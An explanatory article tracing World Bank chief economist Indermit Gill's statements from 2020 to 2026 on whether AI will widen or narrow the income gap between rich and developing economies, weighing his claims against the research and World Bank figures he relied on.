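# Indermit Gill on whether AI will widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor countries

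## 2020 to 2025: Gill on catching up, and why countries cannot leapfrog AI

Indermit Gill was chief economist of the World Bank Group, the international development lender, from September 2022 to August 2026. He has made several public statements about how AI will affect the income gap between rich countries and developing economies, meaning low- and middle-income countries. In January 2020 he argued that countries cannot leapfrog a technology like AI. In June 2026 he warned that AI could widen the gap, as Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reported. By August he was calling AI a "lifeline" in the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

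Gill has a doctorate from the University of Chicago and is best known for introducing the idea of the "middle-income trap", in which countries grow out of poverty and then stall well short of rich-country incomes. According to his official World Bank biography, *Indermit Gill*, he was a professor of public policy at Duke University and a non-resident fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, from 2016 to 2021. He then returned to the World Bank as a vice president and became chief economist on 1 September 2022. He retired in August 2026, according to a Reuters report in the Ghanaian Times, *World Bank names Nobel laureate as chief economist* (2026), and the World Bank (2026) appointed Michael Kremer to succeed him from 1 October.

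### Three questions about the gap

Convergence means that poorer countries' income per person rises as a share of rich countries' income. Divergence means that the share falls. Arguments about AI and the gap tend to run together three questions:

- Do poor countries gain from AI, ending up richer than they would have been without it?
- Does the gap narrow?
- Does it narrow faster than it would have done without AI?

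The answers can differ. Suppose a country has 10% of a rich country's income per person, and its income per person grows 3% a year while the rich country's grows 1.5%. Now suppose AI adds half a percentage point to the poorer country's growth and one point to the rich country's.

| | Rich country | Poorer country | Poorer country's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| In 20 years, without AI | 135 | 18.1 | 13.4% |
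| In 20 years, with AI | 164 | 19.9 | 12.1% |

In this example, AI makes the poorer country about 10% richer than it would otherwise have been. The country's income still rises relative to the richer country's, from 10% to 12.1%, but the gap narrows more slowly than it would have without AI. The claims that AI helps poor countries and that it holds back convergence can therefore both be true here.

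The poorer country starts out growing 1.5 points faster than the rich one, so the gap would widen only if AI added over 1.5 points more to the rich country's growth than to the poorer one's. If a poorer country is growing only as fast as the rich country, any extra growth that AI gives the rich country would widen the gap.

### The 2020 essay

Gill's first substantial statement on AI was *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world* (Brookings, 2020), a blog essay that summarized academic research on technology for lay readers. He started from the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that changes production and daily life across the economy. He counted four since 1800: the steam engine, electric power, information technology and AI.

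Gill first argued that new technologies are coming into widespread use faster. He put the time from invention to widespread use at about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for information technology, and he expected about 10 for AI. The figure for AI continues the pattern of halving, and Gill wrote that there were reasons to believe it but did not give them. He concluded from the trend that countries need large, coordinated investments, because they have less time to act and the advantage of moving first is as big as ever.

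Then came leapfrogging, which means skipping an older technology and going straight to a newer one. The familiar case is the mobile phone: many countries never built out their landlines and lost little by it. Gill accepted that case but thought it a poor guide to AI, and his reasoning ran roughly like this:

- A landline does one job, and a mobile phone does the same job, so a country that has the second can do without the first.
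- A general-purpose technology builds on the ones before it. Information technology needs electricity. Firms that wanted to use electric power, in Gill's account, first needed the ways of organising work that came in with steam.
- Regulation, education, infrastructure and social attitudes matter as much as the technology, and a country cannot import those in a box.
- A country that wants to overtake another therefore has to catch up with it first.

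Gill therefore concluded that leapfrogging is "practically impossible" for technologies of this kind. It is hard to dispute that computers depend on electricity. The link from steam to electric power is less certain, and Gill asserted it in a sentence without naming a country that had tried to skip the steam age and failed. His argument also applies only to overtaking and shortcuts. A country can gain from AI without overtaking anybody, and it can narrow the gap by growing faster than rich countries, even if it goes through every stage in order.

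Gill thought people's worries about jobs were misplaced. In his reading, earlier waves of automation had cut labour's share, the part of the value firms produce that goes to workers as pay, and raised the share going to owners of capital, but had not caused mass unemployment. He inferred that countries with efficient taxes and transfers would have an advantage, because they could spread the gains.

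Most of the essay is about the resulting contest between China, the United States and Western Europe. Gill gave China the edge in money, citing its $1.68 trillion Made in China 2025 plan. He gave the United States the edge in business practice, because lighter regulation lets its firms put inventions to use sooner, and Western Europe the edge in redistribution. He expected the United States "to call the shots for the rest of the century". China was the only developing economy whose prospects he examined at any length. Poor countries barely appear, so readers have to infer what the essay implies for them from its claims about lags and leapfrogging.

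### What the figures on lags measured

Gill cited *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) as evidence that the lags have shrunk. In it, the economists Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies, from mule spindles (1779) to the internet (1983), across 139 countries. They compared curves showing how much each country used a technology over time. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but some start later and some level off lower. The horizontal shift gives the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The vertical shift gives the intensity of use, which is how heavily a country uses the technology once it has it, after allowing for the country's income.

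The lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, where it can then stay rare for decades. Gill described it as the time to widespread use. The average lags also match his figures only loosely: 110 years for steam and motor ships, 73 for passenger railways, 47 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Lags are clearly shorter for newer technologies, as he said, and he did warn that they are difficult to measure precisely. But AI is not among the 25 technologies, and his ten-year figure for it is an extrapolation.

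The averages also hide the differences between countries, which matter most for poor ones. Electricity reached the fastest tenth of countries within 16 years but took 71 years or more to reach the slowest tenth. For the internet, the figures were 3 and 9 years. Arrival times have converged, but intensity of use has diverged. Comin and Mestieri put average intensity outside the West at 47% of the Western level and found a larger shortfall for newer technologies than for older ones.

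They then used their estimates in a growth model to see how much of the income gap between countries these two patterns could explain. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The model reproduced about three quarters of that widening. Late arrival accounted for about half of the divergence that the model generated in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, faster arrival narrowed the gap, but weaker use more than offset this. If the intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial levels, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

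The model also implies that the cost of a lag is roughly its length multiplied by the growth rate at the technological frontier. Around 1820, non-Western countries were about 42 years behind Western ones on average. At the pre-industrial growth rate of 0.2% a year, a lag that long costs about 8% of income. At the modern rate of 2%, it would cost more than half, and even a five-year lag would cost about a tenth. If AI speeds up growth at the frontier, each year of delay will cost more, so a short lag is less reassuring.

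Intensity of use is a catch-all for whatever holds back a particular technology in a particular country, and Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why it diverged. They also dropped about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, but they still found the divergence in every alternative specification they tried.

Comin (2016), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, conjectured that the explanation was know-how. In his account, firms learn what a new technology is good for by using the previous one, and workers pick up the skills on the job or in schools that already teach them, so countries that adopted early become increasingly good at adopting. He called the potential for leapfrogging "over-hyped", even considering mobile phones, because people in developing countries had found great uses for some new technologies but people in rich countries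 had found even more. Internet use in the median non-Western country was about a third of the Western level.

This position is milder than Gill's, since Comin regarded leapfrogging as exceptional and Gill thought it practically impossible. It is also better supported, because it comes with a mechanism and data on use. The research Gill cited therefore supports his pessimism about shortcuts, but mostly through the finding on intensity, which he left out. He knew the distinction, since he noted in the same essay that internet use spread sooner in the United States but further in Europe. He didn't make the same comparison for poor countries. If AI follows the historical pattern, it could reach nearly every country within a few years and incomes could still diverge.

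### Stalled convergence and the middle-income trap

When Gill returned to the World Bank, he focused mainly on growth in developing economies and saw that it had begun to slow well before the pandemic. He recalled the analysis in *Looking back, looking forward* (2026), an interview with OMFIF, a think tank for central banks and public investors. Potential growth, the fastest growth an economy can sustain without rising inflation, had fallen in emerging and developing economies from around 6% a year in the 2000s to 5% in the 2010s. His staff projected about 4% for the 2020s under good conditions, but conditions turned out to be poor.

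The fullest statement of his view in these years was the *World Development Report 2024*, which World Bank staff wrote under his guidance. The World Bank's announcement of the report, *Middle income trap hinders progress in 108 developing countries* (2024), placed the middle-income trap at about 10% of US income per person, or roughly $8,000. Three quarters of the world's people live in the 108 middle-income countries. Only 34 economies had moved from middle to high income since 1990, and more than a third of those had either integrated with the European Union or discovered oil.

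Gill's explanation was that countries use the wrong strategy for their stage. Some rely on investment alone for too long, and others "switch prematurely to innovation". The report's remedy is a sequence:

- Low-income countries concentrate on investment.
- Lower-middle-income countries add infusion, which means bringing in technologies from abroad and spreading them through the economy.
- Upper-middle-income countries add innovation, and begin to push the frontier themselves.

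South Korea is the model case. Samsung, once a noodle-maker, licensed technology from the Japanese firms Sanyo and NEC to make television sets, while the government expanded university places to supply the engineers. The company became an innovator only later. South Korea's income per person rose from $1,200 in 1960 to $33,000 in 2023.

Gill (2025) compared Brazil's labour productivity with Korea's in *The Middle-Income Trap*, a set of slides he presented in Tallinn that May. Korea had kept gaining on the United States. Brazil had skipped infusion, and Gill labelled its path "leapfrogging prematurely to innovation". The meaning of "leapfrogging" has shifted a little since 2020, from skipping a technology to skipping a stage of learning, but the idea is the same. A comparison of two countries can illustrate a sequence but not prove it, and Korea and Brazil differ in much besides the order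 of their policies. The number of escapes from the middle-income trap is also small, at most 22 once the EU and oil cases are excluded.

According to the slides, if output depended only on machinery, buildings and schooling, a worker in a middle-income country would produce about 71% as much as a worker in the United States. The actual figure is 21%. Most of the gap therefore comes from how well countries use what they have, which is consistent with what Comin and Mestieri found about technology.

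Whether poorer countries have stopped catching up depends partly on whether one counts countries or people. Gill said in the OMFIF interview that the median middle-income economy had about 6% of US income per person in the 1970s or 1980s and still had about 6% in 2024. China and India, by far the largest middle-income countries, have been catching up, although Gill warned in Tallinn that India could need 75 years to reach even a quarter of the US level. Low-income countries have done worst, and he described their last ten years as a lost decade with no income growth.

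In his foreword to the June 2025 edition of the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects*, Gill wrote that the forces behind convergence were "now in retreat". Growth in developing economies had fallen from 5.9% a year in the 2000s to 5.1% in the 2010s and 3.7% in the 2020s. This slowdown alone does not mean divergence, since rich countries may be slowing too, but Gill also expected poor countries to recover less from the pandemic. He forecast that by 2027 income per person would be roughly at the level predicted before the pandemic in high-income economies, but 6% below it in developing economies. He pointed to weakening trade and investment and mounting debt, and recommended rebuilding trade relations, repairing public finances and creating jobs.

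Gill seems to have said little in public about AI between 2022 and 2025. He didn't mention it in that foreword or in the Tallinn slides, even though the Tallinn event was a conference on digital government. But in his sequence, using foreign AI systems across a lower-middle-income country's economy would count as infusion, and rushing to build its own frontier models would repeat what he took to be Brazil's mistake.

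## June and July 2026: faster world growth, but perhaps a wider gap

Gill returned to AI in his foreword to the June 2026 edition of the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects*. The World Bank published the same text on 11 June as a blog post, *Three trends that could unlock a golden decade for developing economies*. He expected the 2020s to be a lost decade for dozens of developing economies, but wrote that AI, investment in clean energy, and regional trade could make the 2030s better.

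His main evidence for the lost decade was that nearly half of developing economies had failed since 2019 to narrow the income gap with the richest countries. Slightly more than half had therefore narrowed it, but the picture is worse when incomes are added up instead of countries. Bank staff forecast that developing economies other than China and India would not, as a group, regain their 2019 position relative to advanced economies until after 2028.

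Gill told OMFIF in July that he expected developing economies to grow 3.6% in 2026, but only 2.6% without China and India. The World Bank's forecast for advanced economies was 1.5%. That gives developing economies outside China and India a lead of about one percentage point in total output growth, but much of it disappears per person because their populations are growing faster. The conflict in the Middle East did make 2026 an unusually weak year. A later World Bank update, *The global economy has been resilient — so far*, reported that growth forecasts had largely held up, but that weaker economies risked falling further behind. If AI favoured rich countries even slightly, many of these economies could go from slowly catching up to falling behind.

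Gill made three claims about AI in the foreword:

- Even if AI disappoints, it will probably lift global productivity growth above its poor average for the 2020s.
- If countries manage AI well, global growth in the 2030s could exceed the average of the 2000s, making it the most prosperous decade since the 1970s.
- Unless developing economies close their shortfalls in computing, expertise and data, AI "could widen rather than narrow the gap between rich and poor countries".

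### How each shortfall would slow catching up

Gill gave figures for computing and languages but did not explain how these shortfalls would hold a country back. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which his staff published in August, explains this more fully. It uses "complements" to mean what a country needs before AI is useful to it, such as power, internet access, skills and local data.

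Developing economies had less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity in mid-2025, and the 24 poorest had less than 0.1%. The first figure includes China, so the other developing economies had even less. Almost no developing economy could afford to catch up by building. The World Bank puts the 2026 investment of five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at about $775 billion, more than Argentina's annual output. A single machine for printing the most advanced chips costs at least $220 million. Countries that cannot build at this scale miss out on most of the profits and skilled jobs from producing AI.

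They can still rent it. The price of running a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. Developers can also download open models and run them on their own hardware. So the lack of data centres matters less for using AI than for producing it, as long as access stays cheap. The bank's staff are not sure it will. Open models fell from 56% of notable new releases in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, and running them at scale takes chips or cloud services that a few countries control.

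Gill also wrote that training data poorly represent the languages of about half the world's people. This affects how much people gain from AI once they have it. English makes up about 43% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, and 61% of the training data sets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The World Bank cites several results on what follows from this:

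- Language models scored about 45 percentage points lower on average in 16 African languages than in English and French, across tests of comprehension, mathematics and general knowledge.
- ChatGPT recognised only 10–20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria.
- When researchers put Egyptian Arabic into formal Arabic sentences, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%.

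Results like these go out of date quickly, and the bank's staff note that newer models work increasingly well in Mali's 13 official languages. But language is only part of the problem. A research group affiliated with Oxford University trained a model on British hospital records to pick out likely COVID-19 patients, and it did much worse in two hospitals in Vietnam, where the patients were different. If AI gives poorer answers in a country, people there will gain less from each use and have less reason to use it.

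Power and internet access are more basic needs. In low-income countries, fewer than half of people have electricity and only about a quarter have internet access. Worldwide, 3.4 billion people lack mobile internet, but 3.1 billion of them live within range of a signal, so cost and other obstacles keep far more people offline than missing coverage does. Many state-owned power companies have to sell electricity to rural households below the market price. Each extra unit they supply worsens their finances, so they ration it. Low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, compared with 40% for middle-income countries.

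The number of job advertisements asking for experience with generative AI rose ninefold worldwide between 2021 and 2024. Demand for AI skills has grown faster in developing economies than in advanced ones, but few workers in developing economies have more than basic digital skills, and some of the best leave. India, for example, lost a net 200 or so leading AI researchers and inventors a month between 2011 and 2024, while the United States gained about as many. Firms also need managers who can reorganise work around a new tool. Reorganising work around electricity took decades, and a country with few such managers will probably be slower to do the same with AI.

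A country that fixes one of these shortages may gain little until it fixes the next. In Thai clinics, Google Health tried out a tool that screened photographs for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' pictures because of poor lighting. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took over a minute in the clinics, which held up the queue. The bank's staff think domestic shortages may hold many countries back more than geopolitics does. For the poorest countries, electricity and internet connections look more urgent than the share of data centres that Gill put first.

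World Bank staff also repeat Gill's 2020 argument against leapfrogging, but they add a point he left out, that richer countries have pulled further ahead in how heavily they use each new general-purpose technology.

### From faster tasks to faster growth

The growth estimates behind the foreword come from a box in the same volume, the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). Its authors are M. Ayhan Kose, the bank's deputy chief economist, and Kersten Stamm. They start from individual tasks, where the gains can be large: 50% or more in some office work, and 15% on average for customer-support agents in the Philippines. How much of this reaches the whole economy depends on several things:

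- the share of tasks that AI can help with, and how much those tasks contribute to output
- the gain in each task
- how many firms adopt AI, and how quickly
- whether the gain comes once or productivity keeps growing faster

If AI raises productivity by 30% in tasks that make up 10% of a country's output, the economy gains about 3%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. In a poorer country where those tasks make up only 5% of output, the same productivity gain adds 0.15 points. Estimates of the share of tasks that AI will make more productive in the United States range from 5% to 15%, and Kose and Stamm expect the share to be lower in developing economies. Gains may also shrink as AI spreads. When some services become cheap, people spend more of their income on things that AI cannot easily speed up, and those come to dominate the economy.

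Economists choose different values for each step, so their totals vary widely. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Briggs and Kodnani estimated about one point. A summary by Stamm in *Global Monthly* (Albert, Selcuk and Vasishtha 2026) gives the median estimate as 0.6 points a year over ten years. All these figures are for the United States.

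Kose and Stamm then built three global scenarios. Productivity growth here means growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. Without AI, they expect it to be 0.8% a year. They also expect global potential growth of 2.2% a year in the 2020s, down from 3.6% in the 2000s and 2.8% in the 2010s. The last column below is a rough sum of that 2.2% and each scenario's extra productivity growth. The actual starting point for the 2030s may differ.

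| Scenario | Extra productivity growth (points a year) | Global productivity growth | Approximate potential growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI effect | 0 | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Midpoint of estimates | 0.6 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Optimistic | 1.0 | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Transformative | 1.9 | 2.7% | 4.1% |

Gill's hope for the most prosperous decade since the 1970s depends entirely on the transformative scenario, the only one that beats the 2000s. That scenario assumes that AI lets the world repeat its strongest ten years of productivity growth on record. Gill attached conditions to the claim, but readers of the foreword could not tell that it described the most extreme of three cases. His more cautious claim is easy to satisfy, since even Acemoglu's 0.07 points would lift productivity growth above its average for the 2020s.

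The middle of the range is also less cautious than it looks. Most of the American studies describe a one-time gain spread over about a decade, but Kose and Stamm applied the midpoint to the whole world for 14 years, from 2026 to 2039.

### Why the scenarios cannot show whether the gap narrows

The global scenarios make the same assumption about productivity for every group of countries. They therefore assume that AI will have almost no effect on the relative income gap, because if it adds equally to growth everywhere, relative incomes move almost exactly as they would have without it. In the earlier example, if AI added a full percentage point to growth in both countries, the poorer one would still go from 10% to 13.4% of the rich country's income in 20 years.

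The same global average is also compatible with slower or faster convergence between rich and poor countries. Advanced economies produce roughly 60% of world output at market exchange rates. If AI adds 0.8 points a year to their productivity growth and 0.3 points in developing economies, the world average is 0.6 points and convergence slows. If it adds 0.4 points in advanced economies and 0.9 in developing ones, the average is again 0.6, but convergence speeds up.

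Kose and Stamm described the scenarios as "illustrative upper-bound exercises" and called the shared assumption "especially optimistic" for developing economies, which have slowed more and are less prepared for AI. They noted that advanced economies would account for most of the boom in the transformative scenario. The few studies that estimate productivity gains for developing economies generally find much smaller gains than for advanced ones, and Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues expect generative AI to widen income gaps in the near term.

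Gill's warning about the gap is therefore better supported than his hope for a golden decade. But neither he nor his staff estimated how much the gap might widen, or how much of each shortfall a country would have to close to prevent that.

### Gill's estimate in July

In his OMFIF interview on 20 July, Gill said that electricity had added about one percentage point a year to growth and information technology about half as much. His staff's early estimates put AI somewhere between the two, with many of the gains arriving only in the 2030s. The box gives similar figures of 0.9 points for electricity in Europe and 0.5 for information technology.

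An extra 0.5 to 1 point would raise potential growth from 2.2% to between 2.7% and 3.2%. That fits Gill's remark that modest use of AI could bring back the growth rates of the 2010s. He also said that a "high case" could bring back those of the 2000s, but this would take about 1.4 extra points, more than he says electricity added. On his July estimate, the 2030s would be clearly better than the 2020s but not the most prosperous decade since the 1970s.

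He gave no separate growth figure for developing economies, where the timing of the boost could matter as much as its size. Suppose AI adds 0.75 points a year to growth in rich countries, but a poorer country gets the same boost ten years later because it first has to build up power, connections and skills. By then, its income relative to rich countries would be about 7% lower than if both had started together. To make up the loss, it would then need a larger boost than rich countries were getting.

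## August 2026 onward: the case that poor countries have more to gain and less to fear

The World Bank published its *World Development Report 2026* on 4 August, the month Gill retired. His signed foreword is far more hopeful than the one he wrote in June. He called AI a lifeline that developing economies should "grasp before it slips away", and wrote that they generally have more to gain from it than richer countries, and less to fear. His staff's figures support the claim about fear fairly well, but their estimates suggest that richer countries have more to gain, at least while poor countries use AI as little as they do now.

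### Gill's argument

Gill started with the scarcity of expertise in poor countries, which is the best reason in the foreword to think that AI might help them more than rich ones. According to the World Bank, sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with 15 in high-income countries. Training enough people could take generations. If an AI tool can give a nurse or a farmer some of a specialist's knowledge, it should be worth more where specialists are rare.

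He made four further claims:

- Developing economies can get these benefits cheaply, without building large models or data centres.
- AI threatens fewer of their jobs, because they are still agrarian and rely on small businesses.
- AI tools have to fit local languages, institutions and ways of working. In Nigeria, a medical AI system that had learned from wealthy countries' data recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions warranted.
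- Countries have to move quickly, because AI is spreading faster than steam power, electricity or the internet did.

The World Bank calls the cheap tools "small AI." "Small" can refer to the model, which may run offline on a phone, or to the task, such as spotting a crop disease. Either way, the tools work with weak power and internet connections. The bank's staff describe five of them in detail. One, Cough Against TB, screens people for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough. It flagged nine in ten of those who had the disease, who then needed a test to confirm it. Two of the five tools reach people by text message or voice call but rely on a large model in the cloud. Poor countries can use such tools without building a large model themselves, as long as someone else builds one.

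World Bank staff recommend three steps: adopting existing AI tools, adapting them to local conditions, and advancing, which means building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. Gill wanted adaptation to be the main approach and thought most developing economies could not yet do much advancing. This is close to his advice on the middle-income trap, which puts infusion before innovation.

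To show the danger of waiting, Gill compared Britain with India. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India when the Industrial Revolution began, and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. A difference in growth of about 0.4 percentage points a year is enough to produce that change, so AI could do lasting harm even if it favoured rich countries only slightly. But the comparison is weak evidence about technology, since India spent much of the period under British rule. Gill also called the resulting gap impossible to bridge, although he had told OMFIF in July that India could double its income per person and then double it again within a couple of decades.

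Gill conceded that AI could close off a route to middle-class work in call centres, software, finance and business services. It could also worsen shortages of electricity and water, and leave poorer countries dependent on foreign technology or forced to choose between rival systems. He also mentioned inequality, misinformation and political repression. He saw these dangers as a reason to act sooner, because passive countries had fared badly in earlier waves of technology. That is a poor answer to the danger he put first, since a country that adopts AI quickly still can't stop foreign companies from automating the work they send there.

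In the OMFIF interview, Gill had also said he was positive about AI in the United States and China, but "even more positive" about countries that do not depend on a few hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. He argued that hyperscalers have to show investors a return and do so by making production more efficient, which usually means spending less on skilled labour. Elsewhere, he said, AI investments are smaller and more spread out, so AI is more likely to help small businesses and farms than to replace skilled workers, "at least for 90% of the economy".

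This argument doesn't distinguish between where companies build AI and where it affects jobs. An American bank can replace a call centre in Manila with an American AI model even if the Philippines has invested little in data centres. The industry that runs such centres employs about 1.3 million people in the country.

### Rori and the Telangana forecasts

Two of the foreword's most striking results come from Ghana and India. Rori is a mathematics tutor that pupils use by text message on basic phones. Henkel and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Ghana in which pupils used it for two 30-minute sessions a week for eight months. According to the World Bank, Rori raised scores by about as much as a year of learning, for about $5 per pupil.

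That is a large effect for the money, but the $5 is a running cost, so it presumably leaves out the phones and the work of developing Rori. The tutor also combines scripted lessons with a large model, and the trial tested the whole package, so it did not separate the effect of AI from that of an hour a week of structured practice. Better mathematics skills will take years to raise national income, and will do so only if the gains last and pupils find work that uses them.

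Burlig and colleagues studied what small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana did with AI weather forecasts. These farmers had relied little on information from the government or its agricultural advisers. Once they had the forecasts, some spent up to a third more on their farms, while others saved up to a net $560 each. Gill quoted only the savings. Both figures are upper limits, so the typical effect could be much smaller, and farmers who spend more gain only if their harvest earns back the extra money.

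### What the job figures count

In its press release, the World Bank (2026) gave different job figures from those in Gill's foreword:

| | Developing economies | High-income countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press release: jobs at risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Press release: jobs that AI could enhance | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Sum of the two | 20.7% | 32.9% |
| Foreword: jobs "susceptible to AI automation" | under a tenth | over a third |
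| Foreword: jobs that AI would enhance | one in six | slightly more |

The press release figures rest on an index that the International Labour Organization (ILO) built with a Polish research institute. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applied it to 135 countries. The index scores nearly 30,000 tasks by how feasible they would be to automate with generative AI, drawing on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI modelling. Each occupation gets an average score and a measure of how much the scores vary between its tasks. An occupation with a high average and little variation is at risk of automation because AI could do most of the job. If the average is lower and the scores vary more, people still have to do some of the tasks, so AI is more likely to help the worker.

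Gill's figure for enhanced jobs matches this index, but his figure for automation in high-income countries is more than double the index's 14.2%. It looks more like total exposure, the sum of the two kinds of job, which is 32.9% in the table and 34% in an earlier ILO estimate. His figure for developing economies can't be total exposure, which is about a fifth there. He may therefore have compared automation in poor countries with total exposure in rich ones, or he may have used a measure with a lower threshold, as the IMF does. The press release figures are safer to use, and they still show a risk in high-income countries about three times that in developing economies.

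The figures measure what AI could technically do, so they don't forecast job losses. Gmyrek and colleagues also found two reasons to be less hopeful about poor countries than the figures suggest.

The first is internet access. Even in low-income countries, most people in jobs that AI could automate are already online, so AI could displace them quickly, but many of the people it could help are not online. Shop assistants, for example, make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all have internet access in Poland and only 4.3% do in Guinea-Bissau. Across 49 countries, people without internet access hold about 67 million of the 442 million jobs that AI could enhance. The true number is probably higher, because data are missing for many of the poorest countries. Gmyrek and colleagues concluded that developing countries may feel the disruption before the benefits.

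The second is that the same occupation can involve different work in different countries. Skills surveys from 46 countries indicate that workers in developing countries do less of the non-routine analytical work that generative AI is best at, even in highly exposed occupations. The index therefore probably overstates both the threat to jobs and the potential gains from AI in poor countries.

### Why fewer losses do not narrow the gap

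AI helps poor countries catch up only if it raises their incomes by a larger percentage than rich countries' incomes. Developing economies have no advantage in jobs that AI could enhance, because these make up a slightly smaller share of their jobs. Automation can also raise total output if the workers it replaces find other work, since the firm still produces as much without them. Counting the jobs AI could either enhance or automate, it could raise productivity in about 33% of jobs in high-income countries and 21% in developing economies.

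Suppose AI raises output by 20% in each job it affects, and all jobs produce the same amount to begin with. If everyone used AI wherever they could, output would rise by 6.6% in high-income countries and 4.1% in developing ones. Now suppose workers in a rich country use AI in half of the affected jobs, while workers in a poorer one use it in only a fifth. Output would rise by 3.3% in the rich country and 0.8% in the poorer one. If the poorer country had started with 10% of the rich country's income per person, it would end up with about 9.8%, even though its own income had risen slightly.

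Fewer job losses would help poor countries catch up if many displaced workers in rich countries stayed unemployed. The gap would then narrow mainly because rich countries were doing badly.

The jobs at risk also account for a larger share of growth than of employment. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. Office work has also given many people, especially women, a way into good jobs in countries that are now rich. There are some early signs of damage. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, and in South Asia generative AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. But other studies have found that AI increases outsourcing or has no measurable effect on it, and average job postings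 across developing economies have not fallen by a statistically significant amount since ChatGPT came out.

### How the optimism fits the World Bank's other evidence

The new report has separate estimates for advanced and developing economies, unlike the global scenarios from June. World Bank staff extended Acemoglu's method to 52 countries, using current AI adoption rates. They expect productivity gains to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones.

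In their most optimistic scenario, AI raises average potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. More than half of the decade had passed when the report came out, so these figures are more useful as a comparison than as a forecast. Developing economies' growth lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so as a group they would still catch up, but less than half as fast. Gill's 2026 forecasts imply that developing economies other than China and India have a lead of only about one point, so a loss of 1.6 points would be enough to make them fall further behind instead of catching up.

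The staff reply that this depends on how much countries use AI. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the report, said in a video in the UN's *World Bank / World Development Report* (2026) that adoption "holds the key". By the staff's estimate, lower adoption explains about two thirds of the difference in productivity gains. That is encouraging, because governments can do something about adoption, but rich countries would still gain more even if the adoption gap closed. If AI raised productivity by 2% in advanced economies and 1% in developing ones, closing that gap would lift the gain in developing economies to about 1.7%.

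Gill's evidence on adoption was that one in five small firms in six developing economies already uses chatbots, only modestly below the American share. The World Bank's survey covers India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, with the United States for comparison:

| Share of firms using | Six developing economies | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots, 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% |
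| Chatbots, 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% |
| AI agents or automated processes, 5–19 workers | 8% | 14% |
| AI agents or automated processes, 20 or more workers | 14% | 42% |

Gill picked one of the two narrower gaps and rounded 17% up to one in five. The gap is far wider among larger firms, which are three times as likely to use agents or automated processes in the United States as in the six developing economies. None of the six is a low-income country, and the survey leaves out informal firms and those with fewer than five workers, although more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves. Differences in the kinds of jobs people do explain only part of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. The share of jobs exposed to AI is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, but in April 2025 internet users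 in high-income countries were 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT.

Gill acknowledged that use of AI is often shallow. His staff think firms could deepen it fairly quickly, because most already use messaging apps, and those that don't use AI often say they don't know enough about it. In one study of start-ups, learning how other firms had used AI raised adoption by 44% and almost doubled revenues. But a chatbot that mentored small businesses in Kenya improved results for those already doing well and worsened them for the weaker ones, whose owners were more likely to follow generic advice that did not suit them.

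Adapting AI locally also requires models that developers can modify, and the staff noted that the share of notable new models that are open has been falling. The number of open models could still be growing, however, and one good model can serve many countries. The staff also point to falling prices, and recommend combining open models with regional computing centres that several countries share. Gill himself proposed buying from many countries and making the parts interchangeable, as India's UPI and Brazil's Pix do for payments. That would make suppliers easier to replace, though his staff warn that mixing them can create technical problems and expose countries to conflicting regulations.

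The evidence is thinnest in health care, one of the services where Gill hoped for the largest gains. Sautmann and Weinert, whose review the World Bank uses, looked at 9,762 studies of AI in digital health. Only 57 tested tools for frontline care with real patients and staff in poor settings, and only 17 of those measured whether the tools improved health, care or efficiency. In Gill's example from Bangladesh, AI raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye disease by 40%, but that figure doesn't measure whether patients kept their sight, which depends on treatment.

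In response, the staff recommend more testing, and contracts that pay suppliers for results. Gill also reported their advice to prefer predictive AI in back offices over generative AI at the front line. That advice is sensible given the evidence, but it is in tension with the promise of expert help for millions by text message or voice call, and Rori is itself an example of generative AI at the front line.

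### A decade for a century

Gill wrote that AI could extend medical, legal, educational and agricultural services to billions of people, "doing in a decade what might otherwise take a century". In 2020 he had thought it practically impossible to leapfrog a technology like AI. The two claims are compatible if adopting and adapting AI is different from overtaking the countries that build it, a distinction Gill made. He expected most developing economies to use and modify other countries' technology for now.

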